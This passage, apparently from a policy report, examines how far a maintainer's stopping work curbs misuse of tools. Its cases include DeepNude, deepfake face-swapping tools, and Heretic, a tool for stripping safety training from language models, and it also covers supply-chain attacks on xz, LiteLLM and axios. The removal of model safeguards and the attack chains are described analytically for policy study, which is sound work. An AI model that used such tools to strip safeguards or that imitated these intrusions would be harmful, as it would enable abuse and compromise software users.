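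Well-known forks do better. *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks* (Robles and González-Barahona, 2012) covers 220 forks mentioned on Wikipedia. In 95 cases both projects were still under development, and in 65 only the fork was. In 44 of those 65, developers had forked because the original had stopped or seemed about to. In another 30 cases only the original was still under development, and seven forks had merged back into the original. Forks that fail quickly seldom get into Wikipedia, so these figures apply to forks that people have noticed.

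The original owner keeps the repository and the project's name in the package registry, so people who install the software by name keep getting the original until they hear about the fork. Robles and González-Barahona counted a project as a fork only if it had a new name, its own website and a separate group of developers. They also noted that copying a repository brings the code and its history but not the bug reports or mailing lists. Only about 36% of the hard forks that Zhou and colleagues found had changed the name, and one fork's owner had kept it to credit the original.

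The owner's advantage disappears if enough people leave together. XFree86 provided the graphical display on many Unix-like systems. After its developers adopted a licence that was incompatible with the GPL, one of the main free-software licences, other developers forked the project as X.Org. Most users and developers soon followed, and the XFree86 core team disbanded. A maintainer who imposes unwelcome restrictions on a tool that can be misused could lose control of it in the same way.

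Developers often fork a project before its maintainer has officially left. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 18 maintainers of forks and original projects, and more than half described a fork that started as an attempt to contribute. Some continued separately after the maintainer rejected their changes or did not reply. One got no response for two months, by which time other people had taken an interest in the fork. A neglected tool may therefore already have a partly built replacement when its maintainer stops.

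Only about 16% of hard forks of active projects exchanged changes with the original after the split. The developers of Marlin, which controls 3D printers, fixed a problem two years after the developers of its fork Ultimaker had. A safeguard that a maintainer adds to the original tool would probably reach some forks late and others not at all.

### More contributions, less code to write

Generative AI has made it much easier to send work to maintainers. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied the rules on AI-generated contributions at 67 prominent open-source projects and communities. The most consistent complaint was that AI makes changes easier to produce but no easier to review. The maintainers of FastAPI, a tool for building web services, call low-effort AI submissions a "Denial-of-service attack on our human effort". The team at curl, a program for transferring data,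 spends time on invented security reports because it investigates security reports first.

Yang and colleagues sorted the rules by their main approach:

- 40 projects accept AI-assisted work under conditions, such as disclosing it or being able to explain it
- 14 treat AI-generated work as inadmissible, often because nobody can be sure who owns the copyright
- 13 apply their ordinary quality standards whether or not the contributor used AI

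The developers of the drawing tool tldraw temporarily closed their project to all changes proposed by outsiders.

Yang and colleagues collected rules and the reasons for them, but did not measure hours spent or count maintainers who quit, so their evidence shows strain but not departures. The projects they sampled are also large, with a median of more than 1,000 contributors among the GitHub repositories. A single maintainer has nobody to share the reviewing with, although a little-known project may receive far fewer submissions. Refusing outside contributions also makes it harder to find a successor later. In the revivals that Avelino and colleagues studied, more than half of the projects had a successor who was already a contributor.

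The same technology makes it easier to take over a code base. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude, Anthropic's AI model, converted about 535,000 lines of Zig in 11 days. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) later looked inside Anthropic's coding tool on his own computer and found an unreleased version of Bun with the names of 563 Rust files. He concluded that the rewritten program was already running on millions of devices. The developer Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Willison quotes, said Bun could now be "in probably any language they want in roughly a week or two".

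Bun is a favourable case. Anthropic bought the project in December 2025, and Sumner, who created Bun and knew it better than anyone, used an unreleased version of the model. Willison describes an elaborate process with trial runs and AI agents that looked for faults in each other's work. A stranger taking over an abandoned tool would start with less knowledge and a smaller budget. But many tools with one maintainer are probably far smaller than Bun, and the stranger would not need to switch programming languages. They could also test the new version against the old one.

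Coding agents save time, and lack of time was the obstacle that successors mentioned most in 2019. But agents can't grant access to the original repository or decide which of two competing forks people should trust. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) argues that when code is easy to produce, coordination becomes the scarce resource. Coordination matters most for a library that thousands of programs install by name, because all their developers have to agree on a successor and switch to it. Someone who downloads a face-swapping program can use whichever copy works. If agents cut the time it takes to replace such a program from a year to a month, its maintainer could prevent at most a twelfth of a year's misuse by stopping work on it.

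## What happened when developers of widely misused AI tools stopped work?

Most of the projects in those studies were harmless. When the developer of a tool that people use to hurt others stops work, the tool may be more likely than average to survive, because its users are unusually determined to keep it, or less likely, because the programmers who could continue it don't want their names on it. Four cases between 2019 and 2026 give some evidence, though its quality is uneven.

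### DeepNude

DeepNude made fake nude images from photographs of clothed women. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) follows the tool's history from launch to sale. DeepNude's creators opened a website on 23 June 2019 with versions for Windows and Linux. The free version put a large watermark over every image, while buyers of a $50 licence got a small mark reading "fake" instead.

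On 27 June the news site Motherboard published an article criticising DeepNude. So many people then tried to download the program that its website went down in less than a day. By its own count, DeepNude had 95,464 active users in June, and Ajder and colleagues think most of the month's activity fell within those 24 hours. The article led the creators to give up, but it had probably also brought them most of their users.

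DeepNude's creators then ruled out any further version, promised refunds, withdrew everyone's right to use the program and urged people who had a copy not to share it, according to the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*. "The probability that people will misuse it is too high," they wrote. But they predicted that "some copies of DeepNude will be shared on the web", according to Thalen's *GitHub bans copies of 'DeepNude' app that undresses women in photos*.

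DeepNude lasted about four days before its creators withdrew it, and Poynter (2019) reported that its code had already spread by then. Other people repackaged the program and offered it through code repositories and file-sharing sites. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* recounts that programmers also reverse-engineered the model inside it and put that on GitHub without the original's simple interface. By September, two new websites were selling what they called an improved version, at prices from $1 a photograph to $20 for a month of unlimited use. The people who did this had no open-source licence to rely on, and the creators' express withdrawal of permission made no visible difference.

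GitHub removed copies that users reported, because they broke its acceptable-use policy. However, it told journalists that it did not "proactively monitor" uploads, and Quartz noted that some versions still seemed to be online after the ban. Several copycat repositories were still on GitHub in the autumn of 2023, more than four years later.

The creators, meanwhile, sold the original DeepNude. On 19 July, about three weeks after writing that they did not want to make money this way, they listed it on an online marketplace for $30,000 and sold it to an anonymous buyer. People were still using the technology that autumn, according to DW's *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise*, which draws on the research by Ajder and colleagues. The possibility of such a sale weakens any agreement with a single developer. Whatever the creators had said about future versions, the buyer had promised nothing,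 and the public did not know who the buyer was.

Anyone willing to look for a copy could therefore find one within days, and people who wanted a simple paid service had one in less than three months. But nobody seems to have counted how many people used the copies, and most of June's users may never have looked for one. The creators said the program was "not that great" and worked only on particular photographs, so many people who downloaded it out of curiosity may have lost interest. The withdrawal may have prevented a good deal of casual misuse in the summer of 2019, even though the software remained available.

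### Two face-swapping tools

Other developers had taken over the code behind the first deepfakes even earlier. An anonymous Reddit user started a forum for face-swapped pornography in November 2017, and Reddit closed it the following February. The user's code became an open-source project on GitHub, and Ajder and colleagues credit its later improvement to programmers working on many forks. By the summer of 2019, the more popular of the two best-maintained face-swapping projects had about 20,000 stars.

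The work's bad reputation did not keep contributors away. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* reports that some of the people who worked on the Reddit user's code set up anonymous second accounts to do so. This is uncommon on GitHub, where programmers usually want credit for contributing to popular software. A programmer needs only a new email address to continue a notorious tool without being associated with it.

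The next tool, roop, replaces a face in a video with one from a photograph. Its developer released it in 2023 and stopped updating it within months, apparently for lack of time and interest, and other programmers continued the work in forks. This is much like the successions that Avelino and colleagues studied, in that the developer left for ordinary reasons, the last version still worked, and people who wanted it to do more extended it. There seem to be no published figures on how many users moved to the forks or how soon the forks became better than the original, so the case gives no estimate of the delay.

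DeepFaceLab was older and more closely connected with abuse. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes it as having direct ties to MrDeepFakes, a website that published sexual deepfakes and ran a forum for the people who made them. Many members of the Reddit forum had moved there after the ban. DeepFaceLab's GitHub page sent users to the MrDeepFakes forum for technical help. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) treats the site as the most prominent market for such material and uses its members' technical discussions to establish how people made deepfakes.

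DeepFaceLab's owner archived the repository in November 2024. The MrDeepFakes forum went offline in May 2025 after a company it relied on withdrew its service. The forum's closure may have mattered more to people who made deepfakes with the tool. Ding and colleagues describe face-swapping models of that generation as demanding a lot of expertise and giving uneven results. The code was still available in the archived repository, but beginners lost a forum where they had been getting their questions answered for years.

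By then, though, many users no longer needed either. Ding and colleagues describe a shift during the 2020s from small face-swapping projects to large image models, which people have adapted into tens of thousands of variants for making sexual images, and to commercial apps that need only one uploaded photograph and a few minutes. People who wanted a fake nude image had better substitutes before DeepFaceLab's owner archived it, so the replacement delay was zero. The delay is harder to judge for people who wanted to replace a face throughout a long video, since an image app does not do the same job. A tool can therefore have a different replacement delay for each use.

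### Heretic's arrival

Heretic, a tool that one developer published on GitHub in late 2025, accounted for more than half of new uncensored models in early 2026. Before Heretic automated the job, according to 10a Labs, removing a model's safety training took working knowledge of how such models are built.

People began using Heretic almost immediately. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, 55.5% of that month's new uncensored models. The number of accounts that had produced at least one uncensored model rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

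People who tried Heretic tended to keep using it. They made 4.6 models each on average, and 48.7% stopped after one, compared with 69% to 75% of people who removed safety training by the older method of retraining the model. One account used Heretic to alter models from 72 families in 79 days.

Average monthly output rose from about 89 uncensored models in the 22 months before Heretic to about 338 afterwards, but this rise overstates Heretic's own effect. If Heretic's share was about 54% throughout the later period, it accounts for some 183 of the 338 models a month. The remaining 155 or so are still well above the earlier 89. Interest in uncensored models may already have been growing towards the end of the 22 months, which the average would hide. Or some of the 155 may have been made with Heretic but not labelled, since 21% of all the original models in the study carried no sign of the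 method used. On the recorded figures, Heretic a little more than doubled monthly output, from about 155 to 338, whereas the before-and-after comparison suggests a near quadrupling. Even the smaller effect assumes that nobody who used Heretic would otherwise have used an older method.

More models also do not necessarily mean more misuse. 10a Labs found that new public applications built on uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. But the rise began to speed up in mid-2025, before Heretic existed. 10a Labs attributes it to the growth of the Ollama registry. 30% of the applications run on a single family of models, which is popular mostly because it is available there by default. Anyone building a malicious chatbot needs only one model that works, so the hundredth altered version of a similar model adds little.

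### The end of Heretic's development

In July 2026 Heretic's developer told users that he would have to stop developing software in the foreseeable future. On 28 November he announced that he was ending his work on the project and archived the repository without naming a successor. He was found dead on 29 November, according to NEWSru.co.il's *В Индии найден мертвым создатель инструмента для снятия ограничений с моделей ИИ* (2026). Users are continuing the project in a fork.

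The July notice gave users more than three months to prepare, so Heretic is a poor guide to what happens when a developer stops suddenly. None of the other three cases is known to have had a similar warning. Despite the notice, the community had not agreed on a successor when the repository closed. The fork has the code but not the original's name, search ranking or followers, and other forks may still compete with it.

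The models that people had already made with Heretic are unaffected. In May the developer told the Financial Times that users had made more than 3,500 models with the tool, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. The 3,500 figure looks high beside data from 10a Labs, which imply roughly 820 original models by early March. The two are compatible if the developer's count included repackaged copies. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 copies for each original, so 820 originals would mean about 2,800 models in total, and users had two more months to make others. The number of downloads doesn't show how many people used the models, because one person or automated program can download a model many times.

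The archived version also still works on every model it could handle on 28 November. Users have lost updates that adapt it to later models, so a fork has to show that it can provide them.

Other suppliers were already serving the same demand. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes a start-up in Palo Alto that markets its AI as one that "doesn't say no". On 31 August it launched a model based on GLM-5.3 with many of the usual safeguards removed. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, that same month, so the start-up took a few weeks at most to alter and launch it. Customers who want a new model without refusals can now buy one, but the start-up may have used its own methods or public tools, so the launch does not show how well people would manage without Heretic.

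### A worked estimate

A week of evidence cannot show how long replacement takes. It is still possible to work out how much the answer matters, using the formula for the share of misuse prevented. Suppose that a government had reached an agreement at the start of 2026 to end Heretic's development. The figures that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Half of the misuse of models made with Heretic depends on new releases of the tool, the stop is certain, and an equally good fork is ready in seven days. Over one year:

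**0.5 × 1 × (7 ÷ 365) ≈ 0.01, or about 1% of the year's misuse**

If the fork takes 180 days to become as good as the original, the result is 0.5 × 1 × (180 ÷ 365), or about 25%. The agreement is the same in both calculations, and it is 26 times as effective in the second. Varying the first term as well gives:

| Replacement delay | 10% of misuse depends on new releases | 50% depends on them | 90% depends on them |
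|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.2% | 1% | 2% |
| 30 days | 0.8% | 4% | 7% |
| 180 days | 5% | 25% | 44% |

The share of misuse that depends on new releases hardly matters if the delay is a week, because even 90% dependence gives a result below 2%, but it matters a great deal if the delay is half a year.

For Heretic, 50% is probably too high, because people who are content with a model they already have do not need another release. The popularity of one family of models among application developers suggests that many of them are content, at least for some time. The share would be higher over three years than over one.

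The delay is more complicated, because a fork starts out identical to the original. It falls behind only when a new model comes out that the old code cannot handle, and catches up when somebody adapts the code, so there may be many short delays instead of one long one. Suppose ten important models come out in a year and the fork supports each one seven days later than the original would have. If everybody whose misuse depends on new releases waits each time, the delays add up to 70 days, and the formula gives about 10%. In practice, most would keep using last month's model for that week, so the true figure would lie between zero and 10%.

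A programmer with a coding agent can probably adapt a well-organised project to a new model quickly. The job gets much harder if the next models differ so much from the current ones that the old approach fails, because it then requires research as well as programming. In that case, losing one expert could delay the work for months.

### Does starting a tool matter more than stopping it?

These cases are weaker evidence than they seem for the claim that one developer can change a great deal by starting a tool but very little by stopping work on it. The claim is plausible, because stopping takes away only future work, but both parts of it need testing.

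The best evidence for the first half is the jump in uncensored models after Heretic's release. But other people might have written a similar tool soon afterwards, since researchers had published work on removing refusals from models in 2024 and hobbyists were already applying it by hand. If somebody else would have released an equivalent six months later, Heretic's developer added only six months of extra models, about 1,100 at the rate of 183 a month, and not every model that people have made with such tools since. The replacement delay therefore applies to starting a tool as well as to stopping work on one. If stopping changes little because other programmers are ready to take over, those programmers would probably also have started something similar before long. The delay is probably longer for starting, because writing the first convenient tool is harder than copying it, so starting a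 tool still matters more than stopping work on it, though how much more is a guess.

The evidence for the other half is mostly that copies remain available. DeepNude copies stayed on GitHub for years, and DeepFaceLab can still be downloaded. But none of the four cases includes a count of users before and after development stopped. If a tool has 100,000 users and 90,000 leave when development ends, the copies will still be online, and an observer who checks only for copies will conclude that nothing changed. Bengio and colleagues expect removal to deter many casual misusers, an effect that this observer would miss.

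These four tools are also a biased sample, because people remember them for having many users, and a tool with many users is more likely to find someone to continue it. Suppose the developers of 20 misusable tools stopped work, four popular tools survived in forks, and the other 16 disappeared without anyone writing about them. A study of the famous cases would find that every tool survived, when only a fifth did. That would matter little to a regulator if the four popular tools accounted for nearly all the misuse, but it would matter more if some of the other 16 might have become popular. The general studies of abandoned projects suggest that such disappearances are common, since most projects that lose all their main developers never find new ones.

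The record may also leave out developers who stopped before release. Some presumably do so after a colleague or an employer objects, and they would leave no repository, forks or newspaper articles. This would be the most effective time to stop, because nobody else has a copy yet. Even DeepNude's creators, who withdrew their program after only four days, were too late to prevent copies from spreading.

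Finally, none of the four stops was planned as an intervention. DeepNude's creators gave up while news coverage was sending them thousands of users. The developers of roop and Heretic stopped for their own reasons, and DeepFaceLab's owner archived a tool that newer ones had already overtaken for many purposes. Nobody arranged for hosts to look for copies on the same day, kept the official name from going to a buyer, or chose a time when no good substitute existed. A planned stop could do better on all three counts. It could also do worse if users saw it as censorship and the publicity drew new developers to the forks, as criticism drew users to DeepNude.

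Heretic offers the best chance so far to measure what happens after a developer stops work. 10a Labs could repeat its count of new uncensored models for each month from March 2026 through 2027, which would provide a baseline before 28 November. The most useful measures would be the total made each month, the share made with Heretic or a fork, and the number of days between the release of an important open-weight model and its first altered version. A lasting fall in the total would mean that the tool's development mattered more than the earlier cases suggest. If the total held steady while that share fell, users would have moved to other methods. A longer wait for altered versions of new models would be the most direct sign of a replacement delay, although researchers would have to allow for models designed to be harder to alter.

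## How do attackers exploit dependence on a few maintainers?

In a supply-chain attack, somebody puts malicious code into software that people already trust and install, usually by gaining the right to publish it. Many programs automatically install a project's new releases, so a maintainer who keeps working can be a bigger danger to users than one who stops.

That right can be abused in several ways. An outsider may steal a maintainer's password or token, or spend months earning the maintainer's trust and then receive the right openly. Maintainers sometimes damage their own software on purpose. When nobody looks after a project, anyone who finds its old faults and forgotten accounts can exploit them. Most of the recent attacks used stolen credentials, but the best-known one, on xz Utils, did not.

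### xz Utils

Nearly every Linux system includes xz Utils, a set of programs for compressing files. For years Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, maintained it more or less alone and without pay. The project's public mailing list and code history show how somebody else gained the right to publish it:

1. In October 2021 a person using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful changes. Nobody has publicly established who this was, or whether it was one person.
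2. In the spring of 2022 other apparent users complained that Collin worked too slowly. "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer," one wrote. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that this was "an unpaid hobby project", and added that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. The people who complained left almost no other trace online, so many investigators suspect that they were part of the same operation.
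3. By early 2023 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March that year published a release for the first time. In the same month Jia Tan arranged for a free Google service that searches open-source software for bugs to send its reports on xz to Jia Tan.
4. In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor. On many servers that accept remote logins, it would have let the holder of a secret key run any command. Jia Tan and at least one other account then pressed Linux distributions to adopt the new version.
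5. On 29 March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, reported the backdoor. Freund had noticed that logins to a test machine took about half a second longer than they should, and had gone looking for the reason.

By then the backdoored version had reached mostly test editions of Linux. Within a few more months, it would probably have reached a large share of the world's servers.

Jia Tan's access was all genuine, so no login check would have stopped the attack. It worked because nobody else had to approve a release and nobody compared the release with the repository. Part of the malicious code was only in the files that Jia Tan packaged for distribution, so even a careful reading of the repository would not have revealed all of it.

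The number of people who could publish xz rose from one to two during the attack. The project would therefore have looked safer in 2023 than in 2021 to anyone surveying publishing rights.

A similar but faster attack took place on npm in 2018. The creator of event-stream, a popular JavaScript package that he no longer used, gave publishing rights to a stranger who offered to help. Within weeks the stranger added code meant to steal bitcoin from users of one wallet program.

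Dependence on one person explains much of both cases. If three people had maintained xz, the complaints would have been less effective and more people would have reviewed the newcomer's work. But this kind of attack takes a lot of work. Jia Tan did more than two years of real maintenance, and the effort failed when one curious engineer discovered the attack.

### LiteLLM in March

LiteLLM lets a program call more than a hundred language models through one interface, and developers install it from PyPI 15 to 20 million times in a typical week. It is open source, but it is run by a company, BerriAI, which has a security director and a staff of engineers. Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026.

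On 24 March they uploaded two versions that stole passwords and keys from any computer that installed them. In its first notice, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the company thought that a maintainer's PyPI account might have been compromised and that the attackers had bypassed the normal release process. A few days later, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, traced the theft to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran automatically. Attackers had already tampered with Trivy. They could get from there to LiteLLM's users because of three decisions by the company:

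- every step of the build ran in the same environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps
- the passwords for publishing releases were stored there permanently
- the build system fetched the scanner without fixing which version it wanted, so it picked up the bad one

The attackers could publish because a machine had publishing rights and passed them to a program that did not need them. No maintainer had to make a mistake on the day of the attack.

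In the LiteLLM compromise, the attackers also took over a maintainer's GitHub account to silence the public warning and deface repositories, and they exposed 70 of the company's private repositories within minutes (Proulx, 2026, *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*). The account that controls a project often also controls the page where users would warn each other about it.

The company and the registry disagree about how long the bad versions were live. Dholakia and Jaff say about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. The longer figure fits the download count better. PyPI puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at roughly 1,700 installations a minute, which would make only 68,000 in 40 minutes even if every installation fetched a bad version. PyPI estimates that between 40% and 50% did, because the other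 users had set their installers to use an older version.

The extent of the harm is much less clear. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that the attack may have exposed the credentials of more than 2,500 organisations, but also that researchers' estimates vary considerably. Build systems install the same package many times a day, so 119,000 downloads could come from far fewer organisations.

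Attackers also use stolen keys to compromise other packages. The same chain of thefts reached telnyx, a package for a telephone and messaging service, where the malicious version stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes. PyPI describes a cycle in which malware collects developers' publishing tokens and attackers use them to poison the next package, which continues as long as they get new tokens. Any project that installs LiteLLM can be compromised next, even if it has many maintainers.

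### LiteLLM in October

LiteLLM rebuilt its release system after March, separating the build steps and replacing permanent publishing passwords with short-lived ones. Attackers still published a malicious version on 21 October, and this time LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and released it (LiteLLM, 2026).

According to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), somebody at the company put a configuration file containing a master key into a public repository on 27 May. Colleagues quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter an experimental system that let AI agents propose changes to code.

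That system held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. The token carried all the owner's rights and did not trigger the second login check that GitHub normally makes before sensitive changes. The attacker used it to collect the tokens of two engineers who had maintainer rights. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that this took a couple of minutes on the evening of 10 October, and that the attacker then deleted the records.

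Eleven days later the attacker tried to make the release system fetch its code from a lookalike repository. The ordinary approval rules stopped the first attempt, so the attacker switched them off with the owner's token. The attacker then used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

Until that week, an engineer could start a release, but a special account tied to a physical device in the office had to approve it. The company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could publish a release, because it wanted to ship fixes more often. Jensen and Wang point out that the old rule might not have stopped the attack, since the owner's token could have removed it. The second engineer's approval gave no protection because the attacker controlled both identities, and Jensen and Wang think the attacker used them mainly to leave ordinary-looking records.

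Lidor Machluf, an outside researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the release at 12:06 UTC, about 26 minutes after it appeared. Staff at the company behind the package noticed nearly an hour later. PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23. Copies distributed as ready-to-run images, which many companies use, stayed up almost an hour longer because, as Jensen and Wang explain, it took time to wake the people with access.

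LiteLLM's bus factor is not public, but neither incident depended on it, since many people could have repaired the code. The company had concentrated authority in a single token, which was stored in an experiment and could override every check its engineers had set up. Giving only a few people access to the images made that access harder to steal but delayed the clean-up.

### axios and the campaign against maintainers

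axios is a JavaScript package that programs use to fetch data over the internet, with about 100 million downloads a week. In March 2026 attackers got it by deceiving one person. The account that the lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, published afterwards, which Solar Designer (2026), in *Re*, quotes at length, describes about two weeks of preparation. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company. They invited Saayman to a convincing online workspace filled with what he presumes were fake staff profiles, and then to a video meeting. During the meeting a message claimed that something on his computer was out of date, and the "update" he installed gave them control of the machine. With it they had his npm login.

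The attackers published the first malicious version of axios at 00:21 UTC on 31 March. When users posted warnings on the project's page, the attackers used Saayman's account to delete them. At 01:38 another axios developer drew attention to the deleted warnings and contacted npm, which removed the malicious versions at 03:15.

The group that targeted Saayman approached other well-known JavaScript developers in much the same way, including the creator of Lodash and the lead maintainer of Fastify (The Hacker News, 2026). These developers refused to install anything, and in some cases the attackers then deleted the conversations and vanished. At least six named people saw through the approach, and one is known to have been fooled. These counts don't give a success rate, because a developer who was fooled but doesn't know it yet has nothing to report, and one who ignored the first message may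 never have realised it was an attack.

The targets all have wide reach, which suggests that the attackers chose them for it. Some maintain packages mostly by themselves, but others belong to teams, and one works on Node.js itself, which has many maintainers. Zimmermann and colleagues had counted the npm accounts with the widest reach in the hundreds, few enough for attackers to work through by hand.

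Amazon has since linked the axios attack to earlier ones, in AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* (29 July 2026). The Record's *North Korean hackers behind major open-source supply chain attacks, Amazon says* lists the attacks as typo-crypto in March 2025, debug and chalk that September, and axios. Defense One (2026) reports that Amazon has only "medium confidence" in the link and bases it partly on reused code and similar methods. Outsiders can imitate both, so the link is weaker than the headlines suggest. Other companies had already blamed North Korea for axios, though. *Microsoft Attributes Mastra AI Supply Chain Attack to North Korea* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Microsoft blames the same group for a June attack on Mastra, an open-source framework for building AI agents.

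The March attacks on LiteLLM and axios were a week apart, but different groups probably carried them out. Datadog (2026) found that the methods did not match and has "reasonable confidence" that the campaigns are unrelated. If so, at least two capable groups were targeting maintainers at the same time.

### Sabotage by the maintainer

In January 2022 the developer Marak Squires published a version of his npm package colors that printed gibberish in an endless loop. He also emptied his package faker, which generates made-up test data. Programs that depended on colors, which had more than 20 million downloads a week, broke. Squires had written more than a year earlier that he would no longer support large companies for free.

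Squires was authorized to publish, so no security measure failed, and the packages had no second owner who could have stopped him or undone the damage. npm rolled faker back to an earlier version, and GitHub suspended his account. Within days, other developers set up a fork of faker, which became the version most people use.

In March 2022 the maintainer of another npm package, node-ipc, added code that overwrote files on computers that seemed to be in Russia or Belarus, as a protest against the invasion of Ukraine.

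Squires could interrupt work at thousands of companies for a day or two, but he could not stop them from using software that did what his did. A maintainer who broke a tool to prevent misuse would face the same limit.

### Neglect

Neglect often leaves flaws in software that attackers can later exploit. OpenSSL, the encryption library behind a large part of the web, had one full-time developer when researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in 2014. The flaw had been in the published software for two years and let anyone read passwords and keys from a server's memory.

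Attackers also exploit accounts that maintainers have forgotten. ctx was a small Python package that nobody had updated since 2014. In 2022 an attacker bought the expired domain in its maintainer's email address, used it to reset the PyPI password and published a version that stole credentials. This was account theft, but it was possible only because the maintainer had stopped looking after the account.

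Old credentials that still work also make team-maintained software vulnerable. LiteLLM's key went uncancelled for 136 days. The same month, a hacker used one developer's GitHub account to replace the published files of a command-line program from OVHcloud, a French cloud company, with a version that stole secrets. Researchers believe somebody had compromised the account in March (Kovacs, 2026, *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI*).

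### How common each failure is

No complete register of such incidents exists, so any ranking relies on public cases. Stolen credentials are clearly the most common method among these. Both LiteLLM attacks and the telnyx, axios and OVHcloud attacks began with a stolen password, key or token. The well-known cases of a hostile successor taking over a project are xz and event-stream, about six years apart, and there are only a few well-known saboteurs.

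However, the count is biased towards attacks that are noticed quickly. A thief with a stolen token has to act before the owner notices, so the malicious version goes out to everybody at once and someone usually reports it within an hour or two. A hostile successor can wait. The xz backdoor was found because one person investigated a half-second delay, and nobody knows how many similar attempts are in progress. The two known cases in six years are therefore a minimum, and the true number may be much higher.

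Neglect is by far the most widespread of the four, measured by exposure rather than by attacks. In 2022 Nusrat Zahan and colleagues examined 1.63 million npm packages and found 2,818 maintainers' email addresses on expired domains. Anyone who bought those domains could have taken over 8,494 packages, about one in 200. Zimmermann and colleagues had earlier estimated that up to 40% of npm packages relied on code with a publicly known vulnerability, partly because nobody had updated it. Most of these weaknesses will never hurt anyone, since most packages have few users.

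Hijacks of established packages are also rare compared with other malware attacks. PyPI notes that most of the malware it sees arrives as new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones, and doesn't involve any existing maintainer.

| Failure | Who held the right to publish | Check that was missing | Does having one maintainer make it likelier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials (LiteLLM, axios) | A thief using a real account or token | Something that could tell the thief from the owner | Unclear |
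| Hostile successor (xz, event-stream) | The attacker, openly | Independent review of the newcomer's releases | Yes |
| Sabotage (colors, faker) | The maintainer | Another owner able to refuse or undo a release | Yes |
| Neglect (OpenSSL, ctx) | A maintainer with too little time, or none | Anyone watching the code and the accounts | Yes |

### Would more maintainers make a project safer?

The "unclear" in the table matters most, because stolen credentials are the most common cause. Every additional person who can publish a release is another person whom an attacker can deceive. Suppose that each account has the same chance *p* of falling to a thief in a given year, that thefts are independent and that any one account is enough to publish. For a project with *n* such accounts:

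**Chance that a thief can publish = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Nobody knows *p*. With an invented value of 1%, the results are:

| Accounts that can publish | Chance of a theft in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% |

A project that goes from one publisher to five becomes almost five times as likely to lose an account to an attacker, but it could make up for this by reacting faster. LiteLLM's malicious March release drew about 780 downloads a minute for 152 minutes. At that rate, a project with five publishers would need to get a malicious release removed in about 31 minutes to have the same expected number of downloads as a project with one publisher that took 152 minutes.

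Removing a malicious release within half an hour seems hard, going by the incidents of 2026. Outsiders usually raised the alarm. Users and security researchers first reported the bad versions of axios and the October release of LiteLLM, and PyPI received 13 reports from concerned users about the March release. The registry then had to act. The other axios developer contacted npm 77 minutes after publication, and npm took another 97 minutes to remove the bad versions. Having a colleague helped, since somebody had to notice that the warnings were disappearing, but no colleague could have brought the total down to half an hour.

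The model assumes that accounts are equally exposed and that thefts are independent, and both assumptions are doubtful. A company can train its staff and check their computers, while a volunteer has only their own caution. One theft can also lead to others, as in October, when LiteLLM's attacker used one owner's token to get the tokens of two engineers. If every release needs two people, the model's chance for ten accounts falls from 9.6% to about 0.4%, but only if a thief has to steal both accounts separately.

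Real data could replace the invented 1%. npm and PyPI have records of how many accounts can publish each package and which packages they have quarantined after a hijack. Comparing hijack rates among packages with similar numbers of downloads would show whether teams lose control of their software more or less often than individuals. Neither registry seems to have published this comparison.

The cases in the news can't show whether attackers prefer projects with a single maintainer. About half of popular npm packages have one maintainer, so if attackers ignored team size, about half of the popular npm packages they hijacked would have one too. But LiteLLM, telnyx, Mastra and OVHcloud's program all belong to companies. Companies might be easier or more rewarding to attack because their build systems hold valuable keys. It is equally possible that attacks on companies get more coverage because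 companies publish detailed reports that journalists read, while volunteers delete the bad version and apologize.

On balance, concentration of knowledge explains xz and the sabotage cases fairly well, but the stolen-credential cases poorly. In the stolen-credential cases, a single account or token could publish without any further check, regardless of who held it or how many colleagues they had. This is always true of single-maintainer projects, and it is true of teams unless they have deliberately set up publishing differently, as the LiteLLM team believed in October that it had.

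AI tools that people misuse are also vulnerable when their only maintainer stops, because users then look for a successor among forks run by strangers, as Heretic's users are doing now. Jia Tan needed more than a year of useful work to get the right to publish xz. A hostile developer might need only a week to attract users by offering the first fork that supports the newest model. Victims may be slow to report the attack, since they would have to explain what they were installing. No public report describes an attack of this kind on Heretic's forks, but it would take little effort.

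## Can a maintainer be persuaded or compelled to limit misuse?

When a maintainer quits, users may end up installing a replacement from someone they don't know. Anyone worried about misuse might therefore prefer that the maintainer stay and make the tool harder to abuse. Some maintainers will take small steps to do this if asked. Companies and governments have forced others to stop working on their tools.

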